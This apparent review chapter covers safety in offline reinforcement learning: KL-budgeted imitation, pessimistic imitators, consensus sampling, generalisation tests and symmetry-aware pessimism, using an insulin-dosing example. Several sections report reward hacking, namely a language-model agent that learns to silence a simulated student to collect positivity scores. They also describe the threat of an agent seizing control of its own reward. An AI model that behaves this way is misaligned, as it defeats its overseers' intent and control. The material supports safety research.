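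In the paper's counterexample, described in the first section, the controller copies a clone that occasionally gives a dose the clinician never gives, so its divergence from her is infinite. More records make the clone less likely to give that dose, but the divergence stays infinite unless the probability reaches exactly zero. If the clone gives the dose once in 2,000 times, it may not harm many patients. The paper's main theorem describes a much worse case, in which the controller abandons the clinician's behaviour completely while staying within its KL budget.

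### What an open-minded imitator can't rule out

The theorem concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which starts with many candidate models of the clinician and gives each a prior weight. After every recorded dose, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that dose, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

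Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, the version that considers the widest range of models. Its candidate models are all the programs that could generate the doses, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. The *description length* of a behaviour, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. "Give the maximum dose at every meal" has a much shorter description than a list of a thousand arbitrary doses.

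Suppose that no patient in the records ever had a reading above 400 mg/dL, and then a patient arrives at 410. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a policy that earns nearly the highest possible proxy reward. Under the proxy that counts only high readings, this policy overdoses the patient at every meal.
2. For every model of the clinician, there is another program that copies it until the first reading above 400 and follows the overdosing policy from then on.
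3. The switching program is longer by Δ bits. These bits describe the proxy reward, the event and how well the policy must score, plus a constant for the code that searches for such a policy. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Both programs gave the same probability to every dose in the records, so no amount of data from before the event changes the ratio of their weights.
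5. Adding up over all the models, programs that switch to overdosing hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of doses at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the overdosing policy gives it.

It follows that

KL(overdosing policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2

for the whole remaining episode, however long it is. (Cohen and colleagues state the looser limit Δ/ln 2, but their proof supports this one.)

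Suppose that the switching program is 20 bits longer, so it has about a millionth of the weight, and that the ordinary model gives an overdose one time in a thousand. If the controller overdoses the patient at every meal after the event, it pays:

| Meal after the event | Imitator's probability of an overdose | Cost in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
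| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5 and later | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The total penalty is 13.9 nats, whether the episode lasts 10 more meals or 10,000. The imitator uses the controller's own doses as further evidence about the clinician, so after three overdoses it predicts a fourth. A clone that takes only the current state as input doesn't update on earlier doses. If it gave overdoses a probability of 0.001, the penalty would be 6.9 nats at every meal, or 690 nats over 100 meals. The weakness mainly affects imitators that take the whole history as input, as language models do.

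The budget limits the total divergence from the imitator over time, and copying the imitator uses none of it. The controller can therefore also copy the imitator until something unprecedented happens, then use the whole budget.

How much this matters depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats covers a Δ of about 29 bits. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, but the code for a search and for Bayes' rule would take thousands of bits in an ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 20-nat budget is unsafe. It is more worrying for agents that run for a long time, because an allowance of 0.01 nats per meal adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 meals.

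The theorem is also a problem only if achieving nearly maximal proxy reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of whatever sets its reward. They consider it plausible that only unsafe strategies of this kind would keep the reward nearly maximal permanently.

### Why more records barely help

The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of records. More data helps only by adding simple events that the records didn't yet contain. Once the records contain a reading above 400, for example, the imitator has seen what the clinician does there. The simplest event still missing from the records then takes longer to describe, which raises Δ.

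Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of records. The proof uses events defined by the step count. After 700,000 meals, for example, "the millionth meal" hasn't happened yet. After a million, "the billionth meal" hasn't, and its description is hardly any longer.

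The billionth meal may be centuries away, and the result gives no upper bound on how long the agent must wait. The practical worry comes more from ordinary surprises. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Limiting total variation instead would fail for the reason given in the previous section, and Cohen and colleagues prove this holds even when the reference is the clinician herself.

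### A language model that learned to say nothing

To test whether a real system behaves like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art when they ran the experiment in 2024. They used its base version, which only predicts text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy.

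The experiments first used a fixed penalty per token, as language-model developers did. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and with a larger penalty it never learned anything. A later version built a limit on divergence from Mixtral into the policy network. At each token, the network chose what share of its remaining divergence budget to use, and the program mixed the network's own distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that choice. The budget rose gradually from zero during the first half of training.

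They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-trained agent does, but the drift they report may be less reliable than it appears from the remaining six runs.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to reply with silence, which the scoring model rates as neutral and rewards with 0.5. Empty lines use few tokens, so the episode has room for many more rewards. These agents also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more. Ten nats weren't enough to change the spacing or to make the student silent every time, but the 10-nat agents used almost all of them trying to silence the student. Most of the penalty came in the first few replies, as in the dosing table above.

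GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript of the agent named first, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points:

| Question | 20 nats against Mixtral | 10 nats against Mixtral | 20 nats against 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

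Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halves the average divergence from Mixtral per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Starting the pattern uses up some of the budget, but continuing it adds almost no divergence. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over an episode rather than the divergence per token.

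A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour differs more from that of the people who wrote the training text than from the base model's, as in the counterexample. Nobody can measure this directly, so it remains a guess.

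The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators wouldn't show, and that reinforcement learning can find and amplify that behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it would be just as simple under a reward that punished it. The experiment also introduced no unprecedented event, since the agent made the conversation strange by itself. It used only one language model and one kind of conversation.

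The paper describes all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty towards a base model. This no longer fits the 2026 recipes that dropped the penalty, where the problem is the absence of a KL budget rather than a loose one.

### When the clone is too sure of itself

Solomonoff induction gives some probability to everything. Neural-network clones can have the opposite fault away from the demonstrations, where they may give almost no probability to most actions. A clone for continuous actions usually outputs a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve over doses. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the variance to how much the expert's actions vary in the recorded states, but nothing in that loss makes the variance grow elsewhere. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that the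 variance collapsed towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, so the clone was most confident where it had the least data.

If the controller has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone has μ₀ and σ₀, then

KL(controller ‖ clone) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / 2σ₀² − ½

Suppose that the clone recommends 4 units, and the controller recommends 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column shows how strongly the penalty pulls a dose of 6 units back towards 4, which is the distance between the doses divided by σ₀²:

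| Clone's standard deviation | KL divergence | Pull towards 4 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 210 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 21,246 | 20,000 |

The controller must then copy the clone's dose almost exactly, however poor that dose is in an unfamiliar state. The updates also become so large that training is unstable. To confirm this, Rudner and colleagues fixed the mean of a clone that reached 60% of the best performance and changed only its variance. As the variance fell, the divergence and the updates exploded, and the returns collapsed or rose more slowly.

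One solution is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with the stored demonstrations and becomes less certain as the distance from them grows. In a test where a simulated robot hand had to open a door, all versions used the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in how they estimated the variance. With the Gaussian process, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With a neural network's own variance, an ensemble of networks or random dropout, it reached 20% at most and then got worse. These neural-network versions all had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so a minimum doesn't solve the problem. The Gaussian process is slower to compute. With 15,000 recorded steps on a simulated running robot, it increased the time for a round of training from 12 seconds to 47.

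Rudner and colleagues want faster learning, so they welcome the wide variance because it lets the agent explore where there are no expert demonstrations. For an insulin controller with a flawed reward, that freedom is the loophole Cohen and colleagues describe. For a patient unlike any in the records, a Gaussian process allows almost any dose with little penalty, while an overconfident clone forces the controller to give a dose that nobody has checked for that patient. Changing the width of the clone's distribution reduces one of these dangers but increases the other.

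### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that can decline to choose. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, whose *pessimistic imitator* works as follows at each step:

1. Rank the candidate models of the clinician by their current weights.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Here α is a small number that the designer chooses.
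3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the clinician, and update the weights on her answer.

Suppose there are four models, α is 0.01, and the first model is correct:

| Model | Weight | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the true clinician | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
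| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian average | | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model D falls below the threshold. The pessimistic imitator gives the small dose 50% of the time and the medium dose 20% of the time, and it asks the clinician the remaining 30% of the time. It never gives the large dose, because model A never does, whereas the Bayesian average gives it 4% of the time.

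As long as the true clinician's model is among those that remain, the imitator's probability for every action is no higher than hers. The KL divergence divides the policy's probability by the reference's, so a smaller reference probability can only increase it:

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ clinician)

Any policy within budget b of the imitator is therefore within b of the clinician. If she would never give an overdose, a policy that gives one with any nonzero probability has infinite divergence from hers. This closes the gap in the counterexample and stops the switching programs in the theorem from raising the imitator's probability of an overdose above hers.

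The true model remains under consideration at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its prior weight. Choosing α therefore requires estimating the prior weight of a model that nobody has identified, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to do so. The guarantee also requires one of the candidate models to match the clinician exactly, which is rarely true for a real person.

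Because the imitator is cautious, even a controller that copied the clinician perfectly would be 0.36 nats from it in the example, which uses up some of the budget. With α = 0.0005, model D would remain, so every dose would have a lowest probability of zero and the imitator would ask every time. A controller with this reference therefore also needs the option of not acting, and ideally a clinician to ask when it doesn't act.

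Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer, since the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But the limit on that sum is so large that, with three doses, a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth and α = 0.001, it would allow about seven trillion questions in a row. The imitator asked far fewer in their test, where it imitated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The true agent was one of the candidates by design.

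### What can stand in for it

Nobody knows how to run this imitator at the scale of a language model. A full version would have to weigh every possible program against the records. Restricting the candidates to fast programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but there are still far too many in practice. Cohen and colleagues therefore have not tested their solution experimentally.

An obvious substitute is an ensemble of separately trained clones. The controller would give each action the lowest probability that any clone assigns it, and use the leftover probability to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members make. If five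 clones trained on the same records all recommend 4 units at 500 mg/dL with near certainty, almost no probability is left for asking. This is a real concern because the ensembles that Rudner and colleagues visualised didn't fully prevent false certainty away from the demonstrations.

A related method does run on existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines k models, of which at least s are assumed safe. A randomly chosen model proposes an output, and the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to

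(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the method rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rounds it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the minimum rule applied to an ensemble. For models A, B and C above, it would abstain 30% of the time. With five rounds it would abstain only 0.24% of the time, but the probability of a harmful output could be up to five times as high. The method needs no list of harmful outputs, but it will pass on any fault that all k models share.

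*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method to groups that include faulty models, and removes the abstentions. If every round fails, the algorithm returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen according to the probability the models gave it. The safety proof assumes a large number of rounds, which makes this rare. But if the models' predictions overlap by only 1%, all 100 rounds fail about 37% of the time when 100 are run. Models disagree most in unfamiliar situations, so a clinic would lose the option of asking for help in the cases where it most needs it.

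The same way of choosing models can apply to theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that with a small enough α, the true theory stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. A clinic could refuse any dose that has more than a 1% chance of causing severely low blood sugar under some plausible theory of the patient's body. This addresses environment shift more directly than imitation does, but the correct theory must again be among the candidates.

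### Making unfamiliar plans unattractive

Staying close to what a person would do also limits what the agent can achieve. A doctor may recognise an excellent result that she would never have reached herself, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could hold back agents that are better than people.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL penalty. Its agent maximises expected reward at nearly every step, but it believes that rewards can fall as low as −L, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that a new plan could improve its rewards only slightly but might lower them a great deal. Whenever the best plan it can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor chooses the action. With L = 50, this happens when even the best plan seems to carry about a 4%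 chance of a permanent reward of −50.

The mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from what they do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step, and that the agent's own optimising policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has.

The random takeovers become rare only slowly. With their schedule and γ = 0.9, mentors would still make about 19% of the choices around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth, not counting the takeovers for safety. Like the Bayesian imitator, the agent weighs all possible programs, so nobody can run it exactly. Its protection also depends on what the mentors have done. If a clinician once gives an overdose by mistake, an overdose is no longer unprecedented, so the safety theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't give one.

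## Testing in environments the data did not cover

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections either hold only for the environment that produced the data or ensure only that the controller will resemble a reference policy. So a clinic that wants to know how its controller will treat new kinds of patients has to test it on them.

### Setting up the test

The clinic first divides its patients, not their meals, into three groups. It trains the controller on the training patients, uses the validation patients to choose settings such as the amount of pessimism, and runs the finished controller once on the test patients. If it changes a setting after seeing the test results, it needs new test patients.

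The controller has to choose the doses during the test, because closely matching the clinician's recorded doses doesn't rule out policy-induced shift. So the test needs a simulator or a trial in which a clinician can overrule the controller.

Other policies should be tested on the same patients eating the same meals, starting with the trusted policy, the clinician's rule. If the controller doesn't beat that rule, the clinic has no reason to switch. The test should also include a plain clone, because if it does as well as the controller, learning from rewards has added only risk. The last policy to include is an online learner, trained by trial and error on simulated versions of the training patients. Its test score gives a rough idea of what a learner can achieve when it isn't limited to a fixed dataset.

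An average over patients can hide serious harm. Suppose 90 of 100 test patients each score 0.3 points a day more than under the clinician's rule, and the other 10 each score 2 points less. The average change is +0.07, even though the controller seriously harms one patient in ten. The clinic should also report the average change for the worst tenth of patients and the number who do worse than under the clinician's rule.

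The number of test patients limits what the clinic can conclude. If the controller harms none of 100 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the clinic would need to test the controller on about 3,000 patients and see no harm. Both figures assume the test patients come from the same population as the patients the controller will later treat.

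Finally, the clinic should change one thing at a time, so that it can tell which change caused a failure. Wibowo and colleagues' five parts of an environment (starting states, observations, execution, dynamics and reward) make a useful checklist. The clinic could raise the simulated patients' insulin sensitivity in steps, keeping everything else fixed, and note where the controller starts to do worse than the clinician's rule. It could then restore the sensitivity and make the glucose sensor read 10% too high, or move the main meal from evening to morning.

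### New game levels and new shopping instructions

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first benchmark for testing offline methods this way. Its two parts change different things about the environment.

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates each level from a number. A new level has a new layout and look, and its obstacles and enemies may behave differently, but the scoring stays the same. The researchers trained PPO, an online learner, for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game. They recorded a million steps of its final policy on those levels as the expert dataset. They used 50 other levels to choose settings and tested each finished policy on 100 levels drawn from the rest.

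WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent receives an instruction, such as to find a blue electric foot grinder for less than $50, and has to choose, customise and buy a matching item. The shop works the same way for every instruction, but the starting page and the rewarded purchase change. The data came from 452 human demonstrations, with 398 instructions for training and 54 for validation. The test used 500 new instructions.

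The Procgen experiments compared behavioural cloning with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) and batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that are common enough in the data. They also tested two sequence models, which use the same type of neural network as language models. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the recent history and the score still to be earned, while the other model uses only the recent history.

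Averaged over the games, cloning scored highest of the offline methods on both the training levels and the new ones, and PPO beat them all on both. The table gives scores on six of the games for the expert data, averaged over five training runs. Each game has its own scale, and each arrow goes from the score on training levels to the score on new levels.

| Game | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
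| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miner | 12.36 → 7.85 | 11.42 → 1.47 | 6.98 → 2.21 | 8.48 → 1.66 |
| Climber | 8.27 → 4.91 | 7.98 → 3.58 | 1.89 → 0.98 | 5.22 → 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.78 → 2.42 | 7.32 → 1.78 | 3.74 → 0.44 | 5.02 → 0.58 |
| CoinRun | 9.48 → 8.26 | 9.42 → 8.08 | 8.58 → 7.22 | 8.52 → 7.74 |
| BossFight | 7.16 → 5.87 | 1.01 → 0.52 | 8.57 → 8.13 | 8.45 → 7.62 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 → 17.69 | 14.39 → 10.72 | 26.36 → 22.42 | 24.11 → 22.88 |

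In Miner, the Decision Transformer scored almost as well as behavioural cloning on the training levels but lost nearly all its score on new ones. The two would probably have looked about equal in a test on held-out steps from the same 200 levels. Cloning also generalised poorly in some games, losing two thirds of its score in Heist.

CQL scores low in Climber and Heist even on the training levels, so much of its deficit comes from failing to learn from many levels at once. Mediratta and colleagues note that methods in such settings usually underfit, and that those that do better in training tend to do better on new levels too.

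Cloning had the highest average score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. An offline reinforcement learning method led in the other four, including BossFight and StarPilot, where all three offline methods beat cloning comfortably. The study's main result is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. This makes the ranking more stable, but it omits the low-scoring runs that a clinic most needs to see.

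Flawed data usually favour offline reinforcement learning over cloning, so Mediratta and colleagues made a second dataset, half from the expert and half from an earlier version of the policy that scored half as much. Cloning still did best on average, though it led in only 9 of the 16 games. To check their implementations, they also trained and tested each method on a single level. In that setting the offline methods roughly matched PPO on most games, and with flawed data offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning on most games, as in earlier studies. The problem therefore comes from having many levels rather than from faulty implementations.

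On WebShop, cloning earned a higher average score than CQL and batch-constrained Q-learning on both old and new instructions. Batch-constrained Q-learning bought exactly the right item slightly more often on the training instructions, but cloning did so most often on the new ones. Longer training improved every method on the training instructions but made it worse on the new ones. The experiments left out IQL and the sequence models, which didn't fit the shop's long pages and changing sets of actions. They also didn't cover product categories missing from the training data.

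Testing on new levels doesn't cover every kind of shift, either. In the standard CoinRun, the coin sits at the end of every level, old or new, so these scores can't show whether an agent learned to go to the coin or only to run to the end.

### More contexts or more data

Mediratta and colleagues then increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the dataset at a million steps, so the data per level fell from 5,000 steps to 10. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, but scores on new levels rose for every method, which narrowed the gap between the two. When they instead kept the 200 levels and increased the data from 1 million to 10 million steps, both scores rose slightly and the gap stayed about the same.

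The comparison changes more than the number of levels, because a new PPO expert was trained on each set of levels before being recorded. An expert that has practised on 100,000 levels probably relies less on the peculiarities of any one level, so its demonstrations may be better to copy as well as more varied. Even so, a clinic with money for another year of data should recruit more patients rather than record the same ones for longer.

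More variety in the quality of play didn't have the same effect. With up to 10 million steps sampled from PPO's whole training run, including its early, unskilled play, every method did badly even on the training levels.

### Why cloning may win, and newer methods

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that pessimistic methods do badly in new environments because they avoid actions that the data don't contain, which leaves them with poor choices in unfamiliar states. A policy trained by behavioral cloning doesn't have this restriction and copies what the expert did in the most similar state it has seen. They present this explanation as a belief and did not test it separately.

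Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if the data don't identify which environment each episode came from, the several real environments can't be distinguished from a single average one. A learner that chooses actions from the current state alone then finds the best policy for the average environment, which may not suit any of the real ones.

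In an example about dosing, half the patients are sensitive to insulin and half are resistant. The clinician can tell which patients are sensitive, but the records don't include this.

| Dose | Value, sensitive patient | Value, resistant patient | Average value | Value in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Large | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

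The clinician gives sensitive patients the small dose and occasionally the medium one, and always gives resistant patients the large dose. In the pooled records, small and large doses therefore always went well and medium doses never did. An offline learner will give everybody a small or a large dose, which averages 0, whereas giving everybody the medium dose would average 0.5. Pessimism doesn't help, because small and large doses are common in the records.

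Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why cloning can generalise better, since a clone copies the teacher and doesn't use the misleading rewards. But in their example, a clone would give half the patients a small dose and half a large one, more or less at random, and would also average about 0. The example explains cloning's advantage less well than it explains why offline reinforcement learning can fail on pooled data.

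Their remedy is to keep each environment's data separate, make a pessimistic estimate of every candidate policy's value in each environment, and choose the policy with the best average. Leaving out constants, its shortfall from the best single policy is at most about

√(ln N / n) + (average uncertainty along the best policy's path)

where n is the number of training environments and N measures how many different policies the learner chooses among. Going from 200 environments to 100,000 divides the first term by about 22. More data from the same environments reduces only the second term, which fits the pattern on Procgen. The clinic can use this approach because its records already show which patient each meal belongs to. But the method aims for the best average over patients, so a rare kind of patient could still do badly.

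Another approach is to generate new situations from the old data. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) train a world model on recorded Procgen play by expert, average and random policies, then train an agent entirely inside it. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded state and runs for a random length. Half the time, the method returns to starting states where the agent recently did better than it had predicted, because the agent probably still has something to learn there. They report much stronger results than earlier methods on new levels of seven games. Mediratta and colleagues' ranking therefore applies to the standard methods of 2024, not to every way of learning from fixed data. An agent trained inside a world model still inherits that model's mistakes.

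### The shape of pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether a method applies it in the same way to equivalent situations. They call two situations equivalent if a *symmetry* connects them, meaning a change to the situation that leaves the value of every action the same. If they are right, the poor results on new levels do not necessarily mean that the clinic should use as little pessimism as possible.

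The calendar month is a simple case, if we assume that a patient's response to insulin doesn't depend on it. Suppose the medium dose is worth 0.5 more than the small one all year round, and the clinic has records from January and February only. A heavy, even pessimism lowers the value of every dose by 10 in both months. A mild, uneven pessimism lowers only the medium dose, by 0.1 in January and 0.3 in February, because the clinician on duty in February gave it less often. If a network continues the trend in a straight line, it will estimate the medium dose's lead as follows:

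| | January | February | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heavy, even pessimism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mild, uneven pessimism | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Mild and heavy pessimism both rank the doses correctly in the two recorded months. By April, mild pessimism ranks the wrong dose first, even though its value estimates are much closer to the truth than those of heavy pessimism.

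Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about a neural network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. If those values are the same in all equivalent training situations, and the best action leads the rest by a large enough margin, then with high probability the network also chooses the best actions in the test contexts. The required margin depends on the network, the data and the true values, but not on the amount of pessimism.

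The other theorem concerns uneven pessimism. For some tasks, two sets of pessimistic values both lead to perfect choices in training, though one is far more pessimistic than the other. In the test contexts, the more pessimistic set still leads to perfect choices, while the milder one is certain to lead to mistakes. The researchers constructed these tasks to prove that such cases exist, so the theorem doesn't imply that mild pessimism usually generalises worse.

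They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow, which has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits somewhere on the circle, and turning the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best. In training, the shoulder is at one of four positions, 90 degrees apart, and in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version, and a perfect policy scores about 1. The table gives average scores over 50 runs:

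| Amount of pessimism | Even: training | Even: test | Uneven: training | Uneven: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The comparison closest to the theorem is between even pessimism of 10 and uneven pessimism of 0.1. Both give perfect training scores, but even pessimism of 10 scores 0.99 in the test, while uneven pessimism of 0.1 scores only 0.73 despite being a hundred times milder. With uneven pessimism of 10, the network already fails in training, so poor generalisation isn't the only reason for its test score of 0.23. The low test score with even pessimism of 0.01 is probably due to the margin in the theorem, since weaker pessimism about bad actions gives the best action a smaller lead.

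### Teaching the policy which differences don't matter

In real offline learning, pessimism depends on what the records cover, and coverage is rarely uniform, so the values the network receives are rarely uniform either. In the calendar example, pessimism depended on which clinician worked in which month.

The usual remedy is *data augmentation*, which creates altered copies of the records, such as the same scene rotated by 90 degrees. Most earlier work adds the copies to the dataset and trains as usual. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend using them when the learner turns its value estimates into a policy, which is the weighted cloning step in IQL. In that step, they train on the original records and add a *consistency loss*, a penalty that grows with the difference between the policy's outputs for a scene and its rotated copy.

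They compared the options using IQL and data from only one shoulder position. The test again used positions anywhere on the circle, and the scores are averages over 20 runs:

| Method | Expert data | Mixed data | Poor data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Train the policy on turned copies | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Same, with weights from the original scenes | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
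| Consistency in the network's last hidden layer | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Consistency in the policy's output | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

With expert data, every kind of augmentation worked. When the data were flawed, the consistency loss on the output was clearly better, though with poor data its results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.22). Augmenting the policy alone did at least as well as augmenting the value network or both, and CQL showed a similar pattern.

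The consistency loss makes the policy act the same way in situations assumed to be equivalent, but it does not ensure that those actions are good. It is useful only if the situations really are equivalent. A clinic could safely require the same dose for the same patient in January and April. It might also require the same dose per kilogram of body weight for children and adults. If children respond differently to the drug, the loss would push the controller to give them the wrong dose.

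The theorems assume infinitely wide networks, perfect choices in the training contexts, and test contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. The arm experiment is a single simple task whose symmetry the researchers knew in advance. They didn't run the Procgen games, so it remains open whether uneven pessimism explains the results there. The results also don't cover a patient with a sensitivity the clinic has never seen, because he isn't a rotated copy of any patient in the records.

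### A fixed rule against learned agents

Many studies leave the trusted policy out of the comparison or include a poorly tuned version of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested how much this matters on a cloud computing task. Every 15 seconds, a controller decides whether to add or remove copies of the program that runs a website. Each copy costs money, but with too few the site slows down or returns errors, which counts as a violation.

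The trusted policy here is the standard rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such programs:

new number of copies = current number × (processor load / 70%), rounded up

With 3 copies at 90% load, the rule asks for 3 × 90/70 = 3.86, so it runs 4. The researchers trained six reinforcement learning algorithms on traffic that wandered up and down at random, with five training runs each. Then they ran the agents without further training on that traffic and on five other patterns. The table shows the average number of violations for the rule and two of the best agents, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and how much more the agents cost than the rule:

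| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC | Extra cost, PPO | Extra cost, SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wandering (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Regular waves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

Every agent that worked at all cost more than the rule on every kind of traffic. On the three calm patterns, the extra spending had no benefit because the rule already had no violations. The agents were clearly better only on random bursts, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and cost 24% more. Zhang and colleagues say the agents also did better on the sudden spike, but in their figures the rule had fewer violations there than any agent.

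Two of the other algorithms mostly failed. One of them, DDPG, learned to run a single copy regardless of traffic. It had the lowest cost of any controller, so a tester who looked only at cost would have ranked it first, but it had 989 violations on steadily rising traffic. That count exceeds the 240 decisions in a run, which doesn't fit the paper's definition of a violation, so the counts are more reliable for ranking controllers than as absolute numbers.

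Zhang and colleagues say the rule succeeded partly because it never trained on any traffic, so it couldn't overfit to one kind. The simulator also suits the rule, because simulated processor load rises linearly with the number of requests per copy and so always gives an accurate measure of demand. The rule might do much worse with a faulty load meter. The agents trained for only 50,000 steps, and none of them started from the rule or stayed close to it, so the study isn't evidence against conservative improvement.

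The study tested only the standard 70% target. A lower target keeps more copies in reserve. For example, with 3 copies at 60% load, a 70% target keeps 3 copies, while a 50% target raises the number to 4. Lowering the target might therefore provide some of PPO's advantage on bursts. Before adopting a learned controller, a clinic should likewise check whether a small adjustment to the clinician's rule would achieve the same gain, because people can read and correct a rule.

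### Reading the results

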